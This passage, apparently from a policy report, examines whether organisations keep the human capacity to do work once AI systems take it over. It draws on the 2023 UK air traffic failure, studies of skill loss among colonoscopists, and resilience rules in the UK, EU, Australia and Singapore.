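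Clearing time is very sensitive to spare capacity. If the restored office could handle only 2,100 cases a day, it would take 120 days to clear the 12,000, and if it could handle exactly 2,000, it would never clear them. An office that has cut its capacity to match normal demand saves money but has no spare capacity to clear a backlog.

The formulas assume that people work at a constant rate, which is probably too simple. If staff began at 15 cases a day and climbed steadily back to 20 over the ten days, they would average 17.5, leaving a backlog of 13,000. The formulas also leave out reconciliation. If the office withdrew the system because it had been wrong for five days, it would also have 10,000 past decisions to recheck. If each took as much capacity as a new case, the total would rise from 12,000 to 22,000 and the clearing time from 24 days to 44.

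When an organisation gives up a system for good, the second formula no longer applies, because the system is never restored. The claims office would need 100 staff to stop the backlog growing, or 134 if they each handle 15 cases a day. Until it has recruited them, the backlog grows by up to 1,200 cases a day, or up to 1,400 at the slower rate.

### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

British air traffic control faced this arithmetic in practice on 28 August 2023, when an automated system that did not use AI failed. NATS (En Route) plc, known as NERL, runs air traffic control for aircraft crossing UK airspace. Its software picks out the UK part of each flight plan and passes it to the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, appointed an independent panel, which reconstructed the day's events in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning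 System Failure* (2024).

At 08:32 the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the code DVL, which meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota but is also the code for Deauville in France. The software took DVL as the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. Since that point came before the entry point, the plan made no sense, and the software shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same hardware, read the same plan and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

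Staff immediately began typing in plans by hand and could manage about 60 an hour. The software handles 700 to 800 an hour at busy times and about 900 at the peak. The Swanwick control centre had seven terminals for manual entry, and with all seven in use, each plan took about seven minutes. At that pace, keeping up with 800 plans an hour would have taken more than 90 terminals. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but its staff weren't trained to enter complete plans. NERL had based the number of terminals and trained staff on their everyday job, which was to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The home insurer sized its team of nine in the same way.

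The shortfall was about 740 plans an hour, but aircraft cannot wait in the air for their plans to be processed. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, and staff used most of their typing capacity to keep the data on airborne flights accurate. To keep traffic at a level staff could handle, NERL and the European network manager limited flights to 360 an hour from 11:00, to 60 soon after noon and to 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27 and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. By then, a backlog had built up at the airports, with passengers stranded and crews and aircraft in the wrong places. The outage lasted six hours, but airlines did not complete the re-routed journeys until the following weekend. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

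Whether the fallback worked depends on the minimum it was expected to provide. NERL reported no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure, which the panel called a significant achievement, but the fallback handled less than a tenth of the normal volume. The CAA chooses which air traffic systems to audit mainly on safety grounds, and lost capacity does not ordinarily affect that choice as long as the fallback is safe. The panel recommended giving lost capacity more weight. An auditor who checked only for safety would have been right to pass this fallback the day before the failure, when its low capacity stranded several hundred thousand people.

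Other weaknesses delayed the repair more than the manual work. No single person was in charge of the incident, and the documents did not show clearly how the systems connected. The engineer on call needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart that could not be done remotely, and colleagues then had trouble verifying the engineer's password details. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the software, it read the plan and shut down again. More than four hours passed before anyone asked the software's supplier for help. The supplier estimates that it then found the answer within 30 minutes.

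The panel also reported that airlines file more flight plan changes during a disruption, as they look for ways around it. The manual desks therefore get more work when capacity is lowest. A claims office can expect a similar increase from customers who call to ask where their money is.

NERL's failure was at least easy to detect. Its software stopped and an alarm sounded, so everyone knew the time of the failure to the minute. If the software had kept running with a fault, NERL would have had to discover the fault first.

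### Evidence that people lose the skill

The fall from 20 cases a day to 15 in the claims office is an assumption, but security agencies also worry about people losing skills to AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, warns that operators in industrial plants may lose the skills to run equipment manually. Measurements of skill loss are scarcer, and the best-known ones come from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

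*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

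The detection rate fell by about a fifth in relative terms. A capacity calculation like the one for the claims office would not have shown this decline, because it would have measured how many patients doctors examined rather than what they found.

The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. They could not adjust for workload. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they cannot rule out that busier doctors hurried. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below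 the 28.4% found before the system arrived. A change in patients or workload would explain this at least as well as a loss of skill.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published objections, adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The first half of that objection is weak, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, also about a fifth, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The figure for advanced growths stayed flat at about 0.06 per examination, but a modest change would not show up in numbers that small.

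Some later writing overstates the strength of this result. *Brainrot* (2026) describes random assignment and concludes that AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities. Once the system was in place, the centres did use the date to decide which examinations had AI, but the fall appeared in a non-randomised comparison between two periods.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect in a later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal, and measured the share in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was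 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. Yuichi Mori co-authored both this study and the Polish one.

The trial does not exactly replicate the Polish study, because the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the last measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, a fallback would work worst in its first days, when the organisation most needs it. The trial is also limited because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and doctors who are still learning may improve over two years regardless of AI. More important, AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors' results while they had it. They may never have relied on it, so their results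 are weak evidence about people who do.

For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), they added that studies of this question differ too much in period, population and method to support definitive conclusions. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI in medical diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and similarly concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

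The colonoscopy studies therefore don't settle whether the danger is real, and they may understate it for an office like the one in the example. Doctors using AI still perform the whole examination and look at every image, and the doctors in Poland and Japan also kept doing some examinations without it. Claims staff whose system decides nearly everything get no such practice, so a finding that doctors kept their skill is weak evidence that claims staff would keep theirs.

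Randomised experiments give stronger evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 participants worked on mathematics or reading tasks. Those who lost an AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help ended, though they may have been weaker to begin with. *Brainrot* also reports an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at reading and debugging it.

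*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) sums up several of these experiments and points out that they do not establish a durable loss of skill. They bear more directly on learning. An organisation's fallback depends on new staff learning the skill as older staff retire, and a trainee who relies on AI from the first day may never learn it. NERL has a similar problem that does not involve AI. The CAA's panel expected the expertise needed to maintain NERL's current flight data systems to be effectively unavailable by 2030, because the staff who have it are retiring. The systems' replacement, once due in 2015, is now due in 2030.

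The way AI help is designed may affect how well people can work without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI support left high-school students worse at mathematics when they no longer had it, while a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. There is less evidence on working professionals. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

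Given this evidence, an organisation would do better to measure how fast its staff work unaided than to assume they have kept their old speed or lost a quarter of it. If each of the 40 claims staff spent one day a month deciding cases without the AI system, together they would decide 800 of the roughly 42,000 cases that arrive in a month, or about 2%. The office would learn its real manual output, and an auditor would have timed results to inspect. It is not known whether a day a month is enough to preserve the skill. Airlines and hospitals have practised working without their automation for longer and have had to settle similar questions.

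### Tasks people never did at this scale

Many automated tasks differ from the examples so far because people never did the whole job, at least not at anything like the present volume. NERL told the panel that reaching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the seven busiest months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also argued that so much manual typing would lead to more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a manual substitute on this scale.

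On cost alone, the case is closer than that verdict suggests. The August failure cost as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years. But those staff would have avoided only part of the loss, and only when this particular system failed. The safety argument is harder to answer, because a fallback that introduces errors into air traffic data may be worse than grounding the aircraft.

NERL's response on the day suggests a more modest fallback. NERL reduced demand to a level that people could handle, gave priority to flights already in the air, and picked out individual flights that could safely take off outside the limits. This needs far fewer people than full manual operation, though they have to be experts. The panel wanted NERL to look for options between the seven terminals and the 200 staff, so that restrictions would start later and affect fewer flights.

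Suppose the claims office had grown tenfold, to 20,000 cases a day, because the AI system made each case cheap to decide. Meeting an MBCO of 60% would take 600 staff, and no manager would pay for them. The office's 40 staff can decide 4% of the cases. That may still prevent most of the serious harm if those are the most urgent cases, so the office must be able to find them without the AI system. If the system also does the sorting, the staff will have 20,000 unsorted files a day when they take over from it.

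A simple rule can reduce the work further. If 19,000 of the 20,000 cases are for less than £100, the office could pay those immediately and check a sample later. The remaining 1,000 would need 50 staff. The office would overpay some people and attract some fraud, which it could probably tolerate for two weeks but not for a year. Such a rule would be unacceptable in some other fields, such as medical imaging, where someone has to read every scan.

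If neither rationing nor a simple rule is acceptable, the remaining protection is a second automated system that does not share the first one's faults. NERL's radio and radar backups use different software from the main systems, but its flight-plan backup uses the same software, mainly, NERL said, because of the cost of developing and testing a second program. The panel asked NERL to review that policy.

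Organisations can also create this problem for themselves. An office that handled 1,200 cases a day with 60 people could have kept doing so after it bought an AI system. If it then lets volume grow to 20,000, it can truthfully argue that manual working is impossible, but its own decisions made it so. The best time to ask what people could still do by hand is before volume grows, while the staff are still there and the office can still limit growth.

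## Operational resilience rules for banks and insurers

Banks and insurers are less free than other organisations to decide that manual work has become impossible, because a supervisor can challenge that decision. Operational resilience rules in the UK, the European Union, Australia and Singapore share a basic procedure. A firm identifies the services whose interruption would do serious harm, sets a tolerance for disruption to each, and maps the people, technology and suppliers they depend on. It then tests whether each service would stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, corrects the weaknesses it finds, and answers to its supervisor for the result.

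Most operational resilience rules for banks and insurers predate the present use of AI and apply to any technology. A bank that approves loans with an AI system must therefore plan for losing that system, just as it must plan for losing a data centre. A rule does more to keep AI use reversible if it requires the bank to have people who can assess the loans than if the bank can comply by signing a contract with a second AI provider.

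### The UK's impact tolerances

The FCA shares responsibility for the UK rules with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The FCA's Handbook requires a firm to ensure it can "remain within its impact tolerance" for each important business service in a "severe but plausible disruption". The firm sets the tolerance at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to its clients or put the financial system at risk. It must state the tolerance as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected.

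Firms must map the "people, processes, technology, facilities and information" they need to deliver each service. If an AI system decides most claims, the map will show only the few people who work alongside it, so it has the same gap as the impact analysis in ISO 22301. Firms must test regularly and after material changes, but they choose the form of the test. The FCA's examples range from paper exercises to tests on live systems, and its suggested scenarios include corrupted data, the loss of a supplier's service and the absence of key staff.

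A firm could satisfy the UK rules by switching to a second AI provider, if it got that provider working in time to keep the service within its impact tolerance. In its supervisory statement on outsourcing, the PRA likewise expresses no preference about how a firm leaves a failing supplier, as long as important services continue.

Suppose the invented home insurer sets a tolerance of three days for urgent claims, so it must decide a claim that arrives on day one by the end of day four. If it lost its AI system and had no handlers, it would breach the tolerance on day four. Its nine handlers can decide 72 of the 120 urgent claims that arrive each day. If they do nothing else and take the oldest claims first, the first breach comes at the end of day eight, with 24 claims from day five still undecided.

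Keeping the nine handlers doubles the time the insurer has to bring in a replacement, even though their output falls below its minimum business continuity objective (MBCO) from the first day. If the second provider needs six days to start, the insurer can stay within its tolerance only because it kept those handlers. So a small team and a second provider can together be a workable fallback when neither would be enough alone.

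However, if the insurer pays for a standby provider that can take over within a day, the UK rules give it little reason to keep any handlers. It has more reason to do so only if it tests a scenario in which both AI systems are unusable, for example because engineers have found a serious fault in a model that both suppliers use. The insurer chooses its own scenarios, but a supervisor can object if they notice that it has left out an obvious one.

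### What UK authorities have said about dependence on AI

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, discusses reliance on AI suppliers separately from the changing threat from cyberattackers in its report *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025). The two dangers need different protection. Even a bank that uses no AI must patch its software quickly and detect intruders, because criminals can use AI to attack it. These defences don't protect a bank that relies on an AI lending model, which it can still lose because the supplier withdraws it or because the model has been making bad decisions.

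The committee's main concern about dependence was that many firms might rely on a few suppliers and be unable to switch quickly. Switching replaces one AI supplier with another, so even fully resolving this concern could leave the financial system with several good AI suppliers and very few people who can assess a loan.

UK firms probably still had many employees who could work without AI in 2024. In a survey of UK financial services that year by the Bank of England and the FCA, 55% of reported AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is now two years old, and employees who review an AI system's proposals don't necessarily keep the ability to work without it. Still, it suggests many firms could have built a human fallback then by keeping existing staff in practice, which is much cheaper than recruiting and training new ones.

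In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to use its power to designate important AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties, which would bring them under direct supervision. The Treasury had held that power for a year but had not yet designated any supplier.

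Direct supervision could make AI suppliers more reliable, but it would not give their customers anyone to do the work if a supplier failed. The stress tests could do more, depending on their design. The committee was thinking of an AI-driven market shock, such as many trading systems selling at once. A test of reversibility would require a bank to deliver a service for two weeks with every AI system switched off.

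The FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on its existing framework, so a UK firm's duty to have any fallback for AI comes from the general rules on impact tolerances. In January 2026, the FCA began a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, led by FCA executive Sheldon Mills.

### DORA and its exit plans

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers most kinds of financial firm. Article 28 requires firms to have an exit strategy for any digital service a supplier provides for a critical or important function, and an AI model delivered as an online service would normally qualify. The firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. Its exit plan must be documented and "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically".

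Article 28's reasons for leaving a supplier suit AI unusually well. They include a decline in service quality as well as the supplier's failure, so a firm has to plan for a model that keeps running while its decisions get worse.

But DORA only requires the firm to plan to transfer the services to "alternative providers or reincorporate them in-house". A bank could do this by contracting with a second AI provider or by running a freely available model on its own computers, since "in-house" refers to who operates the service, not whether people do the work. A bank's exit plan can therefore comply with DORA by replacing one AI system with another, without involving loan officers.

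DORA also requires contracts for important functions to provide a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps delivering the service while the firm moves to another or brings the work in-house. This helps a bank that is leaving because of price or the supplier's financial trouble. But a bank that is leaving because the model has been rejecting good borrowers can't safely keep using that model during the transition, so it needs another way to assess loans until a replacement is ready.

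Separate continuity duties in Article 11 cover AI systems that a firm builds itself as well as those it buys. Firms must test their digital continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include switchovers to redundant capacity and backups. As expected in a law on digital resilience, success depends largely on how well backup technology replaces the original. A bank could therefore pass every test without finding out whether its staff can work without the AI system.

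"Sufficiently tested" is also vague. DORA does not say how often firms must test exit plans or require them to move any real work during a test. A bank might consider it sufficient to discuss the plan in a meeting, while its supervisor might expect it to run a sample of loan applications through the alternative. A trial with real applications would at least show how long the move takes. Firms are likely to underestimate this because they must test a new model before they can use it to make decisions.

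Under DORA, the European supervisory authorities can designate suppliers as critical and make recommendations to them about risks. If a supplier does not address those risks, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts, which could make reversibility urgent. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If a bank runs models from two AI developers on a single cloud platform, an order to suspend use of that platform would cut off both.

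### Australia's CPS 230

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. Its operational risk standard, *CPS 230* (2023), took effect in July 2025. It requires firms to be able to continue their critical operations "within tolerance levels through severe disruptions, with a credible business continuity plan".

In Australia, insurers must treat claims processing as a critical operation unless they can justify leaving it out. The home insurer would therefore find it harder to exclude claims processing there than under ISO 22301, where its own analysis largely determines the scope.

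For each critical operation, an Australian bank or insurer sets the longest disruption it would tolerate, the most data it would accept losing, and the "minimum service levels the entity would maintain while operating under alternative arrangements". The last of these is very close to a minimum business continuity objective (MBCO). Unlike a British insurer, which can satisfy the UK rules with a time limit alone, an Australian insurer has to work out how many claims it would decide each day while its normal system is unavailable.

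CPS 230 also requires the firm to maintain the capabilities its plan depends on, including "access to people, resources and technology". If the insurer's plan relies on staff manually assessing 120 urgent claims a day, it needs the 15 handlers this takes, and keeping only nine would breach an enforceable requirement. If the plan relies on a standby AI system instead, the insurer needs no handlers, as under ISO 22301.

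The testing requirements are the most useful part of CPS 230 for verifying reversibility. A firm must hold a continuity exercise every year, and its testing programme must cover all its critical operations and include disruptions at important suppliers. APRA can also require a firm, or a whole class of firms, to test a scenario APRA chooses. Without a new standard, it could tell every home insurer to spend a day deciding claims with no AI system available, and compare the results.

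### APRA's letter on AI

On 30 April, APRA (2026) sent a letter about AI to every firm it regulates, after examining a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. Many were already trying out or introducing AI in work such as sorting claims, processing loan applications and detecting fraud. Some depended heavily on one supplier for several uses. Few had shown robust contingency planning or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI supplier.

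APRA selected the firms and did not publish how many there were, so "few" can't be turned into a percentage. They were among the largest in the country, and large firms generally have more continuity staff than small ones. Smaller firms have therefore probably not done more testing, although some of them may have less AI to replace. The finding covers contingency plans and exits, but APRA did not report how many firms could do the work by hand.

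The letter's most important requirement for reversibility is that "credible fallback processes are required" where AI supports critical operations. This follows an expectation that firms assess how relying on AI affects their resilience and continuity. Both appear in a list on information security, alongside patching and penetration testing. If a manager passes that list to the cybersecurity team, the team may improve protection against intruders without planning for what happens if an AI claims system is withdrawn.

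APRA doesn't define a fallback process. Another part of the letter sets expectations for changing suppliers ("substitution, portability or exit arrangements"), so APRA probably means more than a second supplier by a fallback process. But APRA doesn't mention people, and an insurer could argue that a set of fixed rules or an older statistical model is a credible fallback.

Whether a fallback is credible depends on what has gone wrong. A second supplier is a credible fallback if the first goes bankrupt, but less so if the problem lies in a foundation model (a large general model that other companies adapt for their own products) that both suppliers use. APRA found that firms often cannot see which foundation models lie behind the software they buy, so an insurer might pay for two AI systems without knowing that they share a fault. APRA also expects firms to consider "systemic failure scenarios"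 when managing this concentration. To take that expectation seriously, an insurer should work out what it would do if several AI suppliers failed together, and for many tasks the only good fallback will involve people.

The letter also says boards should oversee an AI strategy with defined triggers for acting when a system does not perform as expected. These triggers address the problem of managers hesitating to suspend a running system and switch over. But a trigger is of little use if nobody measures the error rate that should set it off, and APRA found weak controls over how firms monitor models after introducing them and how they decommission them.

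The letter has limited legal force. APRA describes it as guidance based on current observations, and a letter to industry cannot amend a prudential standard. APRA's *Prudential practice guide* to CPS 230 similarly puts the standard's enforceable paragraphs in blue boxes and treats the rest of its text as guidance. Anything the letter describes as "required" is therefore binding only under duties that already existed, chiefly the duty to have a credible continuity plan.

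The letter still has practical weight because APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately. If an insurer has no fallback for an AI system that decides its claims, APRA could argue that the insurer's continuity plan is not credible under CPS 230 and that the insurer had notice of this view from April 2026. The insurer could reply that its second supplier makes the plan credible. APRA would then have to explain why a second supplier is not enough, and the letter contains only part of that argument.

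### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore has gone further than the other three in writing supervisory guidance specifically about AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial supervisor, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations as stronger oversight with clear accountability, management of risks over an AI system's whole life, management of risks from third-party AI, and a proportionate approach. The list does not include a fallback that humans can operate, although contingency planning could be part of managing lifecycle or third-party risks.

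In its November 2025 draft, MAS expected institutions to develop contingency plans for high-risk AI as part of the controls over a system's life cycle, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, another law firm's summary, adds that MAS expected contingency planning for third-party AI and that a firm using a supplier's model remained fully accountable. Neither summary specifies whether people or another system should take over.

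The industry's response shows how easily a discussion of stopping AI can overlook the work the AI was doing. The draft referred to "kill switches", and ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, told MAS that these may not be feasible for some systems. It asked when MAS would expect a switch that disables a system immediately and when lesser controls would be enough, such as slowing the system down or sending tasks elsewhere ("fallback routing"). That is a fair engineering question, but even a switch that works perfectly would leave the home insurer with 600 undecided claims a day, and tasks sent elsewhere may go to another model.

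The draft also proposed that firms judge the importance of each AI use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. ASIFMA accepted impact and reliance but objected to complexity, pointing out that a simple model can harm customers far more than a complicated internal tool. The industry's support for measuring reliance is useful because a supervisor could attach a fallback requirement to it. For example, a firm that rated its reliance on a claims system as high might have to show how it would decide claims without the system.

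ASIFMA also wanted the guidelines to focus on AI that a firm buys directly, not AI that suppliers use to deliver other services. It argued, correctly, that firms cannot control or even see much of the latter, but this also makes such AI hard to reverse. If the home insurer hires a company to assess damage to houses, and that company replaces its surveyors with a model, the insurer has lost a human fallback without buying any AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the final expectations include accountability for managing the risks of third-party AI.

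ASIFMA did not object to a twelve-month transition but suggested more time for difficult areas, which the final timetable provides. Tan reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* puts oversight and risk management systems in the first phase, and life cycle controls and capability in the second. The draft guidelines listed contingency plans for high-risk AI under life cycle controls. If the final guidelines do the same, those plans would not be due until October 2028, but a firm should check the final wording before relying on either date.

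An insurer that introduces AI in early 2027 and writes its contingency plan two years later could by then have let go most of the claims handlers it would need to fall back on.

MAS's binding rules on technology also favour restoring systems over switching to manual work. Banks must set a recovery time objective of no more than four hours for each critical system. A bank can meet that with a standby copy, but would find it very difficult to call in trained staff and start manual work across a large operation in that time. A bank with a limited budget will therefore spend it on the standby copy first.

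Like Britain, Singapore has separate work under way on attacks that use AI. In July 2026 MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce on cyber and technology risks from the most advanced AI models, according to Tan. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. That consultation would be a good time to ask who takes over an agent's work when a firm switches the agent off.

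### Where a second AI provider is enough

In the table, "second provider" means another company's AI system doing the same task.

| Rule | What the firm must have | Would a second provider satisfy it? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK impact tolerances | The ability to keep important services within tolerance | Yes, if it starts in time and works in the scenarios tested | Full compliance since March 2025 |
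| DORA exit plans | A tested way to leave a supplier without disruption | Yes, expressly | Since January 2025 |
| CPS 230 | A minimum service under alternative arrangements | Yes, unless the scenario disables both providers | Since July 2025 |
| APRA's letter on AI | Credible fallback processes for critical operations | Doubtful in a failure that affects several suppliers | Guidance since April 2026 |
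| Singapore's AI guidelines | Contingency plans for high-risk AI, in the draft | Nothing in the summaries of the draft rules it out | Phased, October 2027 and October 2028 |

Supervisors have good reasons to accept a second provider as a backup. It can usually handle the full volume, whereas people may manage only a fraction. Customers get much the same service, and the firm does not have to pay staff to wait for a failure. APRA calls its framework "technology and vendor agnostic", and a supervisor that prescribed a recovery method might force some firms to use a worse one. A second provider is often the best option when a supplier goes bankrupt or an outage is local.

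Replacing one AI system with another is a poor solution when the reason for withdrawing the first also applies to the second. Two lending models trained on similar records may both reject the same group of good applicants. A court might forbid certain kinds of automated decision, whoever supplies the software. A bank's board might stop trusting AI for a task after a serious error and want people to do it until someone finds the cause. The UK and Australian rules could cover all these cases as written, if supervisors insist on scenarios in which no AI system is available for the task.

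### Powers and penalties

UK regulators can order an independent review of a firm, restrict its business, censure it publicly or fine it with no statutory limit. They can also act against individual senior managers. In 2022, they fined TSB, a retail bank, £48.65 million over a failed move to a new IT system, under rules that predate the impact tolerances.

Under DORA, each member state sets its own penalties for financial firms, and supervisors can also order a firm to stop a practice. A critical supplier that does not cooperate with its overseers faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The daily penalties push suppliers to give overseers information and access, but they do not directly address staffing at the banks.

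If APRA finds material weaknesses under CPS 230, it can require an independent review and a programme of repairs, add conditions to a firm's licence, or make the firm hold more capital. In 2023, before CPS 230 took effect, APRA raised the health insurer Medibank's capital requirement by A$250 million after a large data theft. MAS can consider whether a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's overall risk, although the guidelines are not law and breaking them is not an offence. In 2023, MAS also raised the capital requirement for DBS, Singapore's largest bank, after repeated disruptions to the bank's digital services.

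No supervisor in these four jurisdictions appears to have publicly penalised a firm for lacking a fallback for an AI system. The rules are recent, and Singapore's guidelines have not yet taken effect. Supervisors also acted against TSB, Medibank and DBS after failures that customers noticed. A missing fallback harms nobody while the AI system works, so a supervisor that waits for harm will act only after the insurer has let its handlers go and then lost the AI system.

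Requiring an insurer to hold extra capital may work better than fining it for keeping too few claims handlers to operate without AI. An insurer that saves six salaries a year this way can treat a fine as an unlikely, one-off cost. If the supervisor instead makes it hold more capital until it passes an exercise without AI, the insurer pays every month and can end the cost by hiring and training people. To impose this requirement before a failure, the supervisor would need evidence from an exercise that the fallback doesn't work.

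## Manual operation in infrastructure, hospitals, aviation and government

Outside finance, some organisations already rehearse working without their automated systems. Power and water companies, hospitals and airlines expect staff to take over when technology fails. In 2026, the US government had to remove one AI supplier's models from its agencies at short notice. These fields differ mainly in who checks that people can do the work and what happens if they can't.

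### Industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies warned about operators losing manual skills in operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that control physical processes such as pumping water. As a remedy, they mainly recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. They also want people involved in decisions, partly because this keeps up the training staff would need in an emergency. But the agencies don't suggest how often staff should run a plant by hand, or for how long.

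They give more specific advice on switching away from AI. A plant should set thresholds for abandoning the AI system, such as when its output falls below a safety limit, and its incident procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the system. Contracts should give the plant control over disabling AI features. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that can "revert to traditional automation or manual" operation.

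Traditional automation here means something like a controller that holds chlorine at a fixed level. Such a controller is often a better fallback than a person, who can't adjust a valve every second. A plant that falls back on one can follow the advice without anyone practising manual work. The document also states that all actions under it are voluntary.

### CI Fortify

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, advises preparing for a longer outage. Its CI Fortify guidance, published in October 2025, encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely. The agency warns that any automated process that runs between the isolated systems and other networks will most likely have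 to be done by hand during that time.

CISA launched a US version in May 2026, out of concern that a hostile state might sabotage infrastructure during a conflict. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to assume that the internet, telecommunications and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access. It also wants operators to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise moving to manual operation in case isolation fails.

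The length of an outage changes what an organisation has to plan for. In iTnews's *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Australian official Heidi Hutchison said a company can do without its billing system for a week or two with little damage, but not for three months. A fallback that relies on overtime and postponed work can likewise cover a short outage but not a long one.

In July 2026 the two agencies and their partners added detailed instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells operators to identify their most important customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a service target for them in megawatts or gallons a day. This target is close to a minimum business continuity objective (MBCO). Operators should then record every connection to their vital systems, build points where they can physically disconnect, and write a plan for disconnecting in stages. They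 should keep a printed copy of the plan and periodically test the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may not expose every dependency.

CI Fortify is about cyberattacks. Whether it also tests reversibility depends on where the AI system runs. Suppose a water company uses a model in its supplier's cloud to decide how much chlorine to add. When the company disconnects, it loses the model, so staff have to test samples and set the dose themselves. But the joint guidance encourages operators to bring outside services inside the isolated network. If the company moves the model onto its own computers, it can pass the same test with the model still running.

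None of this is compulsory. The Australian agency is not a regulator, and Hutchison told iTnews that the Department of Home Affairs would decide what, if anything, becomes mandatory. In the US, CISA began piloting voluntary assessments of operators, including their ability to work in isolation. Its regional offices were to support this work despite heavy staff losses. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that regional staff would stop doing several older assessments because of their workload. This is a poor sign for the new programme, which depends on the same offices.

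The law firm Crowell & Moring argues, in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), that operators will find the advice hard to ignore after an incident, when it could count against them in examinations, insurance disputes or lawsuits. The argument is reasonable, although the firm sells help with this. The risk gives operators a motive to prepare, but mostly to produce documents they could show a court.

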